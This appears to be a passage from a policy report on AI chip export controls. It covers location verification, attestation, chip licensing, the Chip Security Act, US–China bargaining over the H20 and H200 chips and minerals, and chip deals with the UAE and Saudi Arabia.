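Ansari considers this method harder to cheat than GPS because a smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. However, the method is accurate to only about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not always Malaysia from Singapore, which is across a narrow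 strait.

Developers have already demonstrated the method on H100s. Alphabet uses a similar method to track its own AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* judged signal timing the most promising approach. Ansari cites its estimate that several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Investigating chips that failed the check would cost extra.

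CSET researchers compared seven ways to check where AI chips are: signal timing, inspections in person, by post and by video, inventory software, GPS, and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to. One of the researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, said in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that only signal timing and in-person inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing. They would still use inspectors to follow up suspicious results. Feldgoise said that nobody can know exactly how much smuggling the checks would deter.

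### Confirming a chip's identity

Timing alone shows only that some device near the server replied. A smuggler could ship the chip to China and leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to reply in its place. Remote attestation is meant to prevent this. The manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip, which the chip uses to sign its replies. If the server sends a new random number each time, nobody can reuse an old reply. The chip can also send a signed report on its software, which would reveal unauthorised changes.

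The H100 already has these features, which NVIDIA designed for cloud customers who share machines with strangers. NVIDIA also uses attestation in Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool it made generally available in May 2026. The tool works with Hopper, the H100's generation of chips, but offers attestation only for the two newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. A program on the customer's servers collects data and sends it to NVIDIA, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026) lists temperature, power use and network delay among the data.

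On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the free tool, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). NVIDIA gave no start date. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). By one estimate that Tavenner cites, smugglers took more than four times that number into China in 2024 and 2025.

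Fleet Intelligence only reads data, so NVIDIA cannot use it to stop a chip. If an owner disconnects its chips from the network, NVIDIA can see that they have stopped reporting but not why. NVIDIA can then refuse the next order or tell BIS. It could already do both, but Fleet Intelligence gives it better evidence.

Anyone who holds a chip can also attack it physically. Ansari argues that the protection need not be perfect. A company that wants to avoid reporting would mostly look for software flaws, which existing protections can address. A state laboratory could open a chip and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips one by one would be impractical. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* likewise predicts that even easily fooled software checks would deter large projects, because their owners would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips.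 This argument is weaker if all the chips share the flawed software, because an attacker could then use the same flaw on every chip.

A more ambitious form of attestation would show what a chip has computed without revealing the model, for example that a training run stayed below an agreed limit. Ansari classifies this as needing more research. The systems covered in the review could attest to work on a single chip, but developers train leading models on thousands of chips at once.

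### Licences that expire

With a time-limited licence, the chip itself would enforce the cut-off. A government or manufacturer would issue a signed digital licence for a set period, and the chip would check it before running at full speed. In a scheme from the research organisation RAND, a chip would fall to 1 per cent of its normal performance once its licence expired. Ansari notes that Intel already unlocks processor features in a similar way through a product called Intel On Demand.

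Another design, by the researcher Petrie, would spread thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Each would control logic that the chip needs and stop it when the licence ran out. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 of these circuits would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks this leaves little room for defences against attackers who measure a circuit's power use or disturb its voltage.

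The main drawback of controls built into the chip is how long they would take to introduce. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If a company began in January 2027, the controls would become widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Most chips sold before then would not have them.

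If chip licensing worked, it would make the threat of a cut-off much stronger. In the earlier example, a company with 100 units of computing capacity still had 98 units one month after a sales ban. If its chips had needed monthly licences under the RAND scheme, it would have had about one unit.

The length of the licence would matter as much as the technology. With monthly licences, a sender could cut off a buyer within weeks, but the buyer would have to rely on the sender's goodwill every month. A five-year licence would make the buyer nearly as secure as an ordinary owner, so it would be of little use to a sender that wanted a quick concession.

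### The Chip Security Act

Congress has considered a much weaker measure. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Congressional leaders have agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Eastland reports that the last lawmaker whose approval the Act needed approved it on 3 December. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

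Under the committee's version of the Chip Security Act, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips within a year of the Act becoming law. The mechanism, which could be software, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic inspections, would have to let officials reliably tell whether someone had diverted the chips. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion, and the Commerce Department would study further safeguards.

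ZDNet Korea reports that the committee's version of the Act did not require location tracking or remote disabling, and that it let the Commerce Secretary waive some requirements that would harm American competitiveness. Eastland says the version for the defence bill requires location tracking or inventory monitoring. But CSET found inventory software, among other methods, insufficiently secure. The Act's effect on smuggling therefore depends heavily on which methods the Commerce Department accepts. Rehman adds that owners could move chips before a periodic inspection if they knew when it was coming.

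The industry has given mixed accounts of whether tracking is possible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who co-sponsored the bill, says NVIDIA staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). NVIDIA did not confirm this, but its announcement about neoclouds came less than three weeks later.

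Even if the Act passes, the government will not be able to turn off a diverted chip. Foster wants to go further, and in 2025 he proposed preventing unlicensed chips from starting up, as Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported. He plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would make advanced chips check for a licence before they connect, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

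### What a cloud provider knows about its customers

A chip's location does not show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Only the data centre's operator can tell which, and even the operator has limited information.

A cloud provider knows the name on the account, who pays the bill, which chips the customer uses and for how long. It can also measure power use and network traffic. CSET pointed out that in 2023, US rules did not require providers to record where their customers were or which chips those customers could use. The November 2026 rule now requires chip suppliers to ask how data centres check who owns their customers.

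The name on an account may belong to a shell company. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, mapped the ownership structure behind a company that had imported $4.6 billion of chips and was already under US scrutiny. It found far smaller sums in the other routes it studied, including $13.4 million of chips sent through south-east Asia and $1.7 million bought by Chinese universities and research institutions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. A provider that checks only a customer's registration papers could easily miss who owns the company. Nationality is also hard to check, and Anthropic withdrew two models from everyone in June 2026 because it could not sort users by nationality.

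The purpose of a customer's computing is even harder to establish. Ansari reports that software has used signs such as power use and network traffic to identify AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. But such software does not show what a model is for, and researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Customers can also hide a large training run by splitting it into smaller jobs. The training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train, could in theory have been divided into 58 jobs of 10²² operations each.

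Better chip security could make it even harder for a cloud provider to learn the purpose of a customer's job. The protected environment that supports attestation can also hide the customer's code and data from the provider. The provider would then need the customer to agree to share evidence about the job.

### Why buyers object to an off-switch

A chip is worth less to a buyer if a foreign government can disable it. Suppose a chip would do one unit of work a year for five years, and the buyer sees a 10 per cent chance each year that someone will permanently disable it before that year's work begins. The buyer can expect 3.7 units of work instead of 5. A rival chip that is only 80 per cent as fast but cannot be disabled would provide 4. If the buyer thought the yearly chance was only 2 per cent, the faster chip would be the better choice, at 4.7 units.

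In these invented figures, the sale depends on how much the buyer trusts the sender. Each use of the switch against one customer would also make other customers more likely to choose a rival.

China raised the issue before any such control existed in law. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's cybersecurity regulator questioned NVIDIA in 2025 about whether location features could be backdoors that gave the United States access to secure systems. NVIDIA denied it and summed up its position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns for the Chip Security Act, quotes this slogan and says that the bill does not require a kill switch. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that an early draft of the bill prohibited features that could disable a chip without due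 process.

These assurances are hard for a foreign buyer to check. NVIDIA publishes the code of the Fleet Intelligence program that runs on customers' servers, but the chip also depends on firmware that NVIDIA signs. China also discourages purchases of American chips to help its own manufacturers, so its questions to NVIDIA are weak evidence of how much security fears alone reduce demand.

Security experts and lobbyists in the United States have also raised concerns about hacking. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) warns that the Act would create an "attack surface", meaning new openings for hackers. An off-switch would increase the danger, because a thief who stole the signing keys might be able to interfere with licences for many chips.

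Ansari describes proposals to share control, for example by requiring a majority of a group of governments to approve certain uses. This would protect buyers from a single government's decision, but the United States could no longer act alone. Ansari also points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for AI verification, inspects nuclear sites with their governments' consent and cannot switch them off.

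### Whether verification would bring more sales

Supporters argue that governments would license more chips if they could see where the chips went. Three companies, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, told congressional leaders in June 2026 that better verification would speed up export approvals and lead to larger contracts, according to Sputnik, a Russian state news outlet that cited NBC. The companies develop location technology and acknowledged that they would benefit. The Semiconductor Industry Association fears that the Act would instead reduce exports.

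The supporters' argument is strongest where diversion is the main concern. A location check directly addresses the diversion risk that led BIS to require licences for Malaysia. It does much less to stop a data centre in Malaysia from keeping its chips and renting them to a Chinese company. For sales to China itself, the check is almost irrelevant because the US government objects to the destination.

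Accepting oversight in exchange for access has some precedent. The 2025 chip agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia included strict security and reporting requirements for selected users, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. Those deals also had diplomatic and commercial motives, so they do not show how many more chips verification alone would secure.

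South-east Asia may soon provide a better test. NVIDIA announced its tracking requirement eleven days after the new country licences took effect. If BIS approves Malaysian neoclouds' applications faster once they install the tool, other buyers will have a reason to accept tracking. If approvals stay slow, those companies will have accepted more monitoring for no benefit.

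## Chip licences in United States–China bargaining

In October 2022, the Biden administration barred NVIDIA from selling its leading AI chips in China. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the aim was to restrict China's access to processors that could support advanced AI and military applications. The administration named no concession that would restore supply, so it was using the controls to withhold chips rather than to bargain. Malaysia, by contrast, may be able to earn more chip licences by cooperating with the US Bureau of Industry and Security.

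Before the controls tightened, NVIDIA had about 95 per cent of China's advanced chip market, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). It kept some of that market by designing weaker chips, including the H20, that complied with the rules. The controls made it harder for Chinese companies to train leading models. But Chinese chip designers such as Huawei gained customers and stepped up their own development, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

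When the Biden administration widened its chip controls in December 2024, China retaliated by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use these materials in semiconductors, satellites and military equipment, as The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) explains. The ban gave China an export restriction of its own that it could later use in bargaining.

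### The H20 restriction and its reversal

In April 2025, the Trump administration began requiring licences for the H20 too, which cost NVIDIA billions of dollars. That month, during a trade war over tariffs, China introduced export controls on certain rare earths.

The administration reversed course that summer and began to approve H20 licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July that the administration had included the decision in a trade deal with China over rare-earth magnets. Officials told NVIDIA that they expected the government to receive 15 per cent of the revenue from licensed H20 sales. By late August, they had published no regulation requiring the payment, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's earnings call.

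NVIDIA estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in a quarter if "geopolitical" issues eased, Fortune (2025) reported. The US government's 15 per cent share would have been $300 million to $750 million. By November, however, licensed sales had brought in only about $50 million, according to Game Industry Library's (2025) summary of a company filing. The government's share of that would be about $7.5 million. Chinese companies had hardly used their new option to buy the chips, and the sales had brought little money to NVIDIA or the US government.

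### Subsidiaries, rare earths and the truce

On 29 September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extends the export restrictions on companies on the Entity List and certain other lists to any foreign company at least half owned by one or more of them. Such a company is subject to the same licence requirements as its listed owners. Previously, a legally separate subsidiary escaped the restrictions unless BIS had listed it by name. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) gives the example of a company owned 30 per cent by one listed firm and 20 per cent by another, which the rule covers even if neither firm controls it.

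The Affiliates Rule covers many kinds of goods, so it threatened far more Chinese businesses than a ban on AI chips. In October, China greatly expanded its rare-earth controls and added new ones on certain industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a truce in South Korea on 30 October. In the central exchange, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026), the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule and China suspended its rare-earth restrictions. China also suspended its older ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, and the truce included tariff relief.

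Both governments had therefore traded away measures they had imposed only weeks earlier, returning to their August positions on subsidiaries and on the rare earths covered by the October controls. American manufacturers gained access to three minerals that China had withheld since 2024, and Chinese exporters gained from lower tariffs. The truce did not lift the ban on NVIDIA's best chips.

The suspensions were temporary, and both governments have since extended them.

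| Measure | Government | Introduced | Suspended until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates Rule | United States | September 2025 | 10 January 2027 |
| Expanded rare-earth controls | China | October 2025 | 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | China | December 2024 | 27 January 2027 |

Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) points out that the Affiliates Rule will return automatically unless BIS acts again. The first suspension lasted a year, and the extension lasts two months. Like a short chip licence, an expiring suspension preserves the threat but gives the other side little assurance beyond the next deadline.

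### The H200 offer

Trump offered China the H200 on 8 December 2025, less than six weeks after the truce. The H200 has roughly six times the performance of the H20, according to The Straits Times' *China gives green light to importing first batch of Nvidia's H200* (2026). NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits. By Baldwin's test, the offer was a reward, because Chinese buyers had expected no H200s.

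In January 2026, BIS made the offer formal by moving such sales to case-by-case review, but only for exports from the United States. An application from NVIDIA to ship H200s directly to China from Taiwan, where TSMC makes them, would still face a presumption of denial (Federal Register, 2026).

The chips have to travel through the United States for testing, which also allows the government to collect a 25 per cent tariff when they arrive. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so an import tariff may be easier to defend in court than the 15 per cent share that officials had wanted from H20 sales. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) quotes remarks in which Trump presented the payment as a main attraction of the deal.

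The other conditions apply to the seller and the buyer. NVIDIA must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need. It must also list any remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the volume cap would allow China just under a million H200s, more than twice as many comparable chips as its own factories were likely to make that year.

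The licensing rule for the H200 does not require the Chinese government to do anything, so any concession Washington wanted in return was left out of it. But the offer meant that Beijing had to decide whether to let the chips into China.

### Beijing withholds its consent

Chinese technology companies ordered more than two million H200 chips. NVIDIA planned to deliver the first 40,000 to 80,000 by mid-February, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Chinese officials held emergency meetings about whether to allow the shipments. They asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they needed and for what purpose, and considered requiring importers to buy a set proportion of Chinese chips as well. Tang and Tran mention reports of a "70:30" ratio.

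In January, Chinese customs officials told shipping agents that H200s could not enter the country. Later that month, while NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was visiting China, its government reportedly approved more than 400,000 of the chips for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Geo News' *Nvidia's first H200 chip shipment granted approval to enter China* (2026). But in February, NVIDIA's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company had earned nothing from H200 sales to China and did not know whether any imports would be allowed (China Daily, 2026).

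By mid-May, the US Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, to buy NVIDIA's H200 chips. Each could buy up to 75,000, for a total of about 750,000, but NVIDIA had not delivered any. A source told Reuters that the companies had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, partly because of changes on the American side that the source did not explain.

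Trump said China "chose not to" approve purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips because it wanted to develop its own, and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the next move was up to Beijing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval*. MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026) reported that Beijing had still not formally approved imports a week later. The January approvals may have come with conditions that the companies did not meet, or the government may have changed its mind.

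The American reward had therefore produced no sales, no tariff revenue and no greater Chinese dependence on NVIDIA. Chinese chipmakers kept a protected market, and Chinese AI companies went without chips they had tried to buy.

### Limited deliveries after May

The United States approved more buyers over the summer, but deliveries were still negligible in mid-July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). That month, Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. The officials wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference (running finished models). Total approvals might stay below 200,000. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* recounts these reports and adds that several large internet companies had each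 received about 10,000 H200s by November.

In the quarter that ended on 25 October, NVIDIA sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed data centre products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. At the full tariff rate, the US government would have collected at most about $600 million on these sales. On 17 November, Kress said NVIDIA was no longer shipping these products to China, but she did not give a reason or say whether shipments would resume. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites CSET's Jacob Feldgoise as saying that China had largely refused to accept H200s even before NVIDIA stopped shipping them.

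Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November. That figure is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's sales. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000, each would have cost only $4,000. Chinese companies had ordered three million of NVIDIA's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards at a list price of about $11,700 each. NVIDIA may not have recorded the sale of most of the chips in Hong Kong, or the estimate may be too high.

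Prices suggest that the restrictions hurt Chinese buyers. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Chinese companies had a use for the chips that Beijing was turning away.

### China's response to the remote-access rule

On 16 November 2026, the United States restricted the overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent advanced chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The next day, China's Commerce Ministry said it would take countermeasures if the United States persisted, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* reported.

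China could have retaliated simply by letting its suspension of the minerals ban expire on 27 November. Instead, on 24 November, the ministry extended the suspension for two months. A subsidiary of China Southern Airlines then announced an order for 50 Boeing jets, which helped China meet a pledge from the May summit.

The extension of the rare-earth suspension is much weaker evidence of restraint than the minerals decision, which came after the new American rule. China announced the extension on 9 November, a week before the rule, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced a two-month extension of the truce in September.

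*China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, a Bloomberg report in the Hindustan Times, suggests several reasons for China's patience. Xi expected to meet Trump again in December and wanted stable relations before a party leadership congress in 2027. Huang, one of the best-known American supporters of selling chips to China, had also resigned from NVIDIA earlier in the month, but the company had just reinstated him after Trump lobbied for his return. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said China could still act and that its response would depend on how much the rule harmed Chinese companies.

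This restraint let the United States keep its minerals and its new rule, at least for now. China kept the truce, and with it a threat it could carry out in January. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University called this threat a "re-escalation switch".

### Whether licences bought minerals

Lutnick's remark about the H20 is the most direct evidence that Washington traded chip access for Chinese minerals. But he had a reason to describe the decision that way, since critics of chip sales would find it easier to accept as part of a trade.

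The truce shows more clearly that export controls can be exchanged for minerals. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes the two suspensions as an exchange, and the governments have extended both to the same date. However, the United States suspended a broad rule on subsidiaries and did not need to license any advanced AI chips to keep its side of the exchange.

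The H200 offer fits this explanation badly. China had already suspended its mineral controls when Trump made the offer, and it kept them suspended for the next year while turning away most of the chips. If the United States granted H200 licences in exchange for minerals, China was supplying minerals for something it did not want to accept. It may still have valued the offer as a sign of goodwill or as an option for later.

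### Whether minerals forced the United States to loosen its controls

China can also be seen as the sender in this exchange, and the United States as the target. On this view, China threatened American manufacturers with a shortage, and Washington relaxed its controls to avoid one. Bloomberg reported that China's export controls helped pressure Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war.

China's market share makes that plausible for some minerals. The US Geological Survey estimates that China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and 36 per cent of the world's mined antimony. Under the calculation used earlier for dominant suppliers, losing a source with 99 per cent of the market multiplies the cost of an input by ten, while losing one with 36 per cent raises it by only a quarter. These are shares of world production, not of American purchases, and companies with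 large stocks could withstand a cut-off for longer.

Fear of retaliation may also have delayed American controls. In November 2026, Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed, which US officials suspect of diverting chips to China. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. If Trump was right, China's leverage worked without an explicit threat, so sanctions datasets would not include it.

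China's leverage had limits. The United States issued the remote-access rule eleven days before the minerals ban was due to return, and it never agreed to sell China Blackwell chips. The H200 offer had other likely causes, including months of lobbying by Huang and the prospect of tariff revenue. Mineral pressure explains the suspension of the Affiliates Rule much better than it explains the H200 offer.

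### An offer meant to slow Chinese chipmaking

Some US officials reportedly concluded that selling H200s while withholding newer chips could slow China's progress towards making its own. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a similar argument to Congress in December 2026, saying that a complete ban would push China to build up its domestic industry, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026). Nvidia would profit from the sales, but the argument could still be right.

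This kind of policy works only if the target country accepts the chips. Tang and Tran wrote in February 2026 that the H200 decision did not appear to be altering China's drive for self-sufficiency. They expected Beijing to treat imports as a stopgap while Chinese factories expanded. The rule was only weeks old when they wrote, but China's later decisions support their judgement. The government reserved H200s mainly for training, a demanding task, and kept the inference market open to Chinese suppliers.

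A made-up example shows why a government might ration chips that its companies badly want. Suppose that, compared with importing nothing, unlimited imports make China better off by 2 units a year while supply lasts. Because these imports also take customers from Chinese chipmakers, a cut-off would leave China worse off by 3 units a year. Limited imports make it better off by 1 unit a year, and a cut-off would then leave it worse off by only 0.5 units a year. The table adds up the results over four years.

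| Policy | Supply lasts four years | Supply stops after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited imports | 8 | −7 |
| Limited imports | 4 | −0.5 |
| No imports | 0 | 0 |

China's best policy is to import without limit if the chance of an early cut-off is below about 38 per cent, to ration imports if it is between that and about 89 per cent, and to import nothing if it is higher.

China had good reason to doubt that supply would last. The United States had restricted the H20 and then released it within a few months. In January 2026, BIS opened the way for H200 licences. That same month, a House committee advanced the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress 30 days to review and potentially block each such licence. Esposito and Sergi argue that every reversal makes the United States less credible as a supplier and speeds up China's search for alternatives.

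Political support for the sales has weakened further since then. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said the "door must be slammed shut" on advanced chips going to China, and its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of risking national security for profit. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records both statements.

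The offer has only partly failed. China accepted some H200s, and its companies ordered millions of weaker NVIDIA cards, so they still rely on American products. China's refusal also partly achieved what the original controls were meant to do, since H200s in a Hong Kong warehouse cannot train Chinese models. But after a year, the offer has not persuaded Beijing to let Chinese companies depend on American chips as heavily as those companies would like.

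### Many bargains at once

The two governments were negotiating over tariffs, aircraft, minerals, subsidiaries and chips in the same months, often at the same meetings, and neither has published a list of which concessions it traded for which. China might have suspended its rare-earth controls in return for tariff relief alone, and Trump might have offered the H200 without any truce. Nobody can test either possibility, because the events happened only once.

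Domestic politics may also explain the remote-access rule. Rush Doshi, a former Biden administration official, attributed the rule to the controversy over Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, the Chinese academic Chen Hong blamed political pressure and rivalry between US departments. If either is right, the rule was not a calculated move in the bargaining with China and is weak evidence of how Washington responds to Chinese threats.

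January 2027 may offer a cleaner comparison, because the suspensions of the Affiliates Rule and the rare-earth controls end on the same day. If BIS let its rule return but kept tariffs and chip licences unchanged, China's decision on rare earths would help to show how closely it ties its controls to the rule. This would still reveal little about most other buyers of American chips, which have neither a near-monopoly on gallium nor a domestic chip supplier comparable to Huawei.

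## Chip licences and data centres in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money to invest and plenty of energy, but they do not make advanced AI chips, and neither has anything comparable to China's control of rare earths. The UAE also fought alongside the United States against Iran in 2026. Between 2023 and 2026, the US government went from requiring a licence for each sale of advanced chips to the UAE to letting named buyers there get them without one. This is the clearest case of chip access being used as a reward, although it is less clear what the reward was for.

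### G42's break with China

In October 2023, BIS extended its chip licensing to more countries, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* reported. The UAE needed licences because BIS listed it in Country Group D:4, a category for countries that raise concerns about missile technology.

The UAE's main AI company is G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. G42 had Huawei equipment and a stake in ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and members of the US Congress were asking about its dealings with China. G42 broke with Chinese firms in November 2023, the month the wider chip controls took effect, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). It disposed of the Huawei equipment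 and the ByteDance stake in 2024, according to CoinGape's *UAE’s Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*.

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, joined the board. G42's promise to divest from Huawei cleared the way for the deal, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*. Around the same time, G42 told US lawmakers that it would stop buying Chinese equipment and sell its holdings in Chinese companies.

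The best evidence of leverage in the Gulf is that G42 gave up equipment and investments it already had, a decision it would have struggled to reverse quietly. But G42 wanted Microsoft's money and technology as well as chip licences, and it might have accepted the same terms from Microsoft without any export controls.

G42 eventually obtained licences for some NVIDIA chips under the Biden administration, but the Trump administration scrapped the Biden-era rules and G42 had to negotiate again. By then its data centres in the UAE used only Western hardware, and it had physically separated the computers from other systems, such as cooling and security cameras. Semafor observed that G42 had little left to offer because its security already met industry standards. Its earlier concessions had not secured lasting access, which is the weakness Schelling saw in compellence.

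G42 also looked for alternatives by building computing capacity in the United States and working with AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm. All three are American chip companies, so working with them could reduce G42's dependence on NVIDIA but not on the US government.

### The agreements of May 2025

President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025 and announced agreements on AI with both countries. The largest project was a campus of data centres in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, about as much electricity as five large nuclear reactors produce. G42 would build it and American companies would help operate it. The Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the computing power as "reserved for US hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies) "and approved cloud service providers". The campus includes Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster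 that G42 is building for OpenAI.

Freifeld reports in *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips* that a draft deal would have let the UAE import 500,000 of NVIDIA's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027. G42 would have received a fifth of them and American companies the rest. If the chips had been B200s, G42's 100,000 a year would have come to 3.6 billion TPP. That is more than four times the three-year national cap that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework would have set for a middle-tier country.

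In return, the UAE promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of US technology. It also agreed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). The matching investment addresses the concern that AI computing would move abroad, but it does nothing to stop chips reaching China.

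Saudi Arabia pledged to invest $600 billion in the United States. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025) lists $20 billion from DataVolt, a Saudi company, for AI data centres and energy infrastructure in the United States. NVIDIA planned to ship 18,000 of its GB300 chips to Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi government, according to *Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, and others strike deals with Saudi Arabia’s Humain*.

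After the agreements, the United States waited until October 2025 to approve chip exports to the UAE, and then only for American companies such as Oracle, after the UAE had agreed to reciprocal investments. G42 had to keep waiting. By holding back part of what it had offered until the UAE had done more, the US government gained five months to bargain over details that the leaders' announcement had left open.

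### The first approvals for G42 and Humain

On 19 November 2025, during the Saudi crown prince's visit to Washington, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy American chips, each up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Free Malaysia Today's *US authorises export of advanced semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025) values that many chips at about $1 billion. For G42, that limit was roughly a third of one year's allocation under the draft deal.

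G42 and Humain had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not publish and was still discussing with them when it announced the approvals. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) suggested making the requirements public as part of a clear plan for exports to the Gulf. Unless they are published, other countries seeking chips cannot tell what the two companies had to do.

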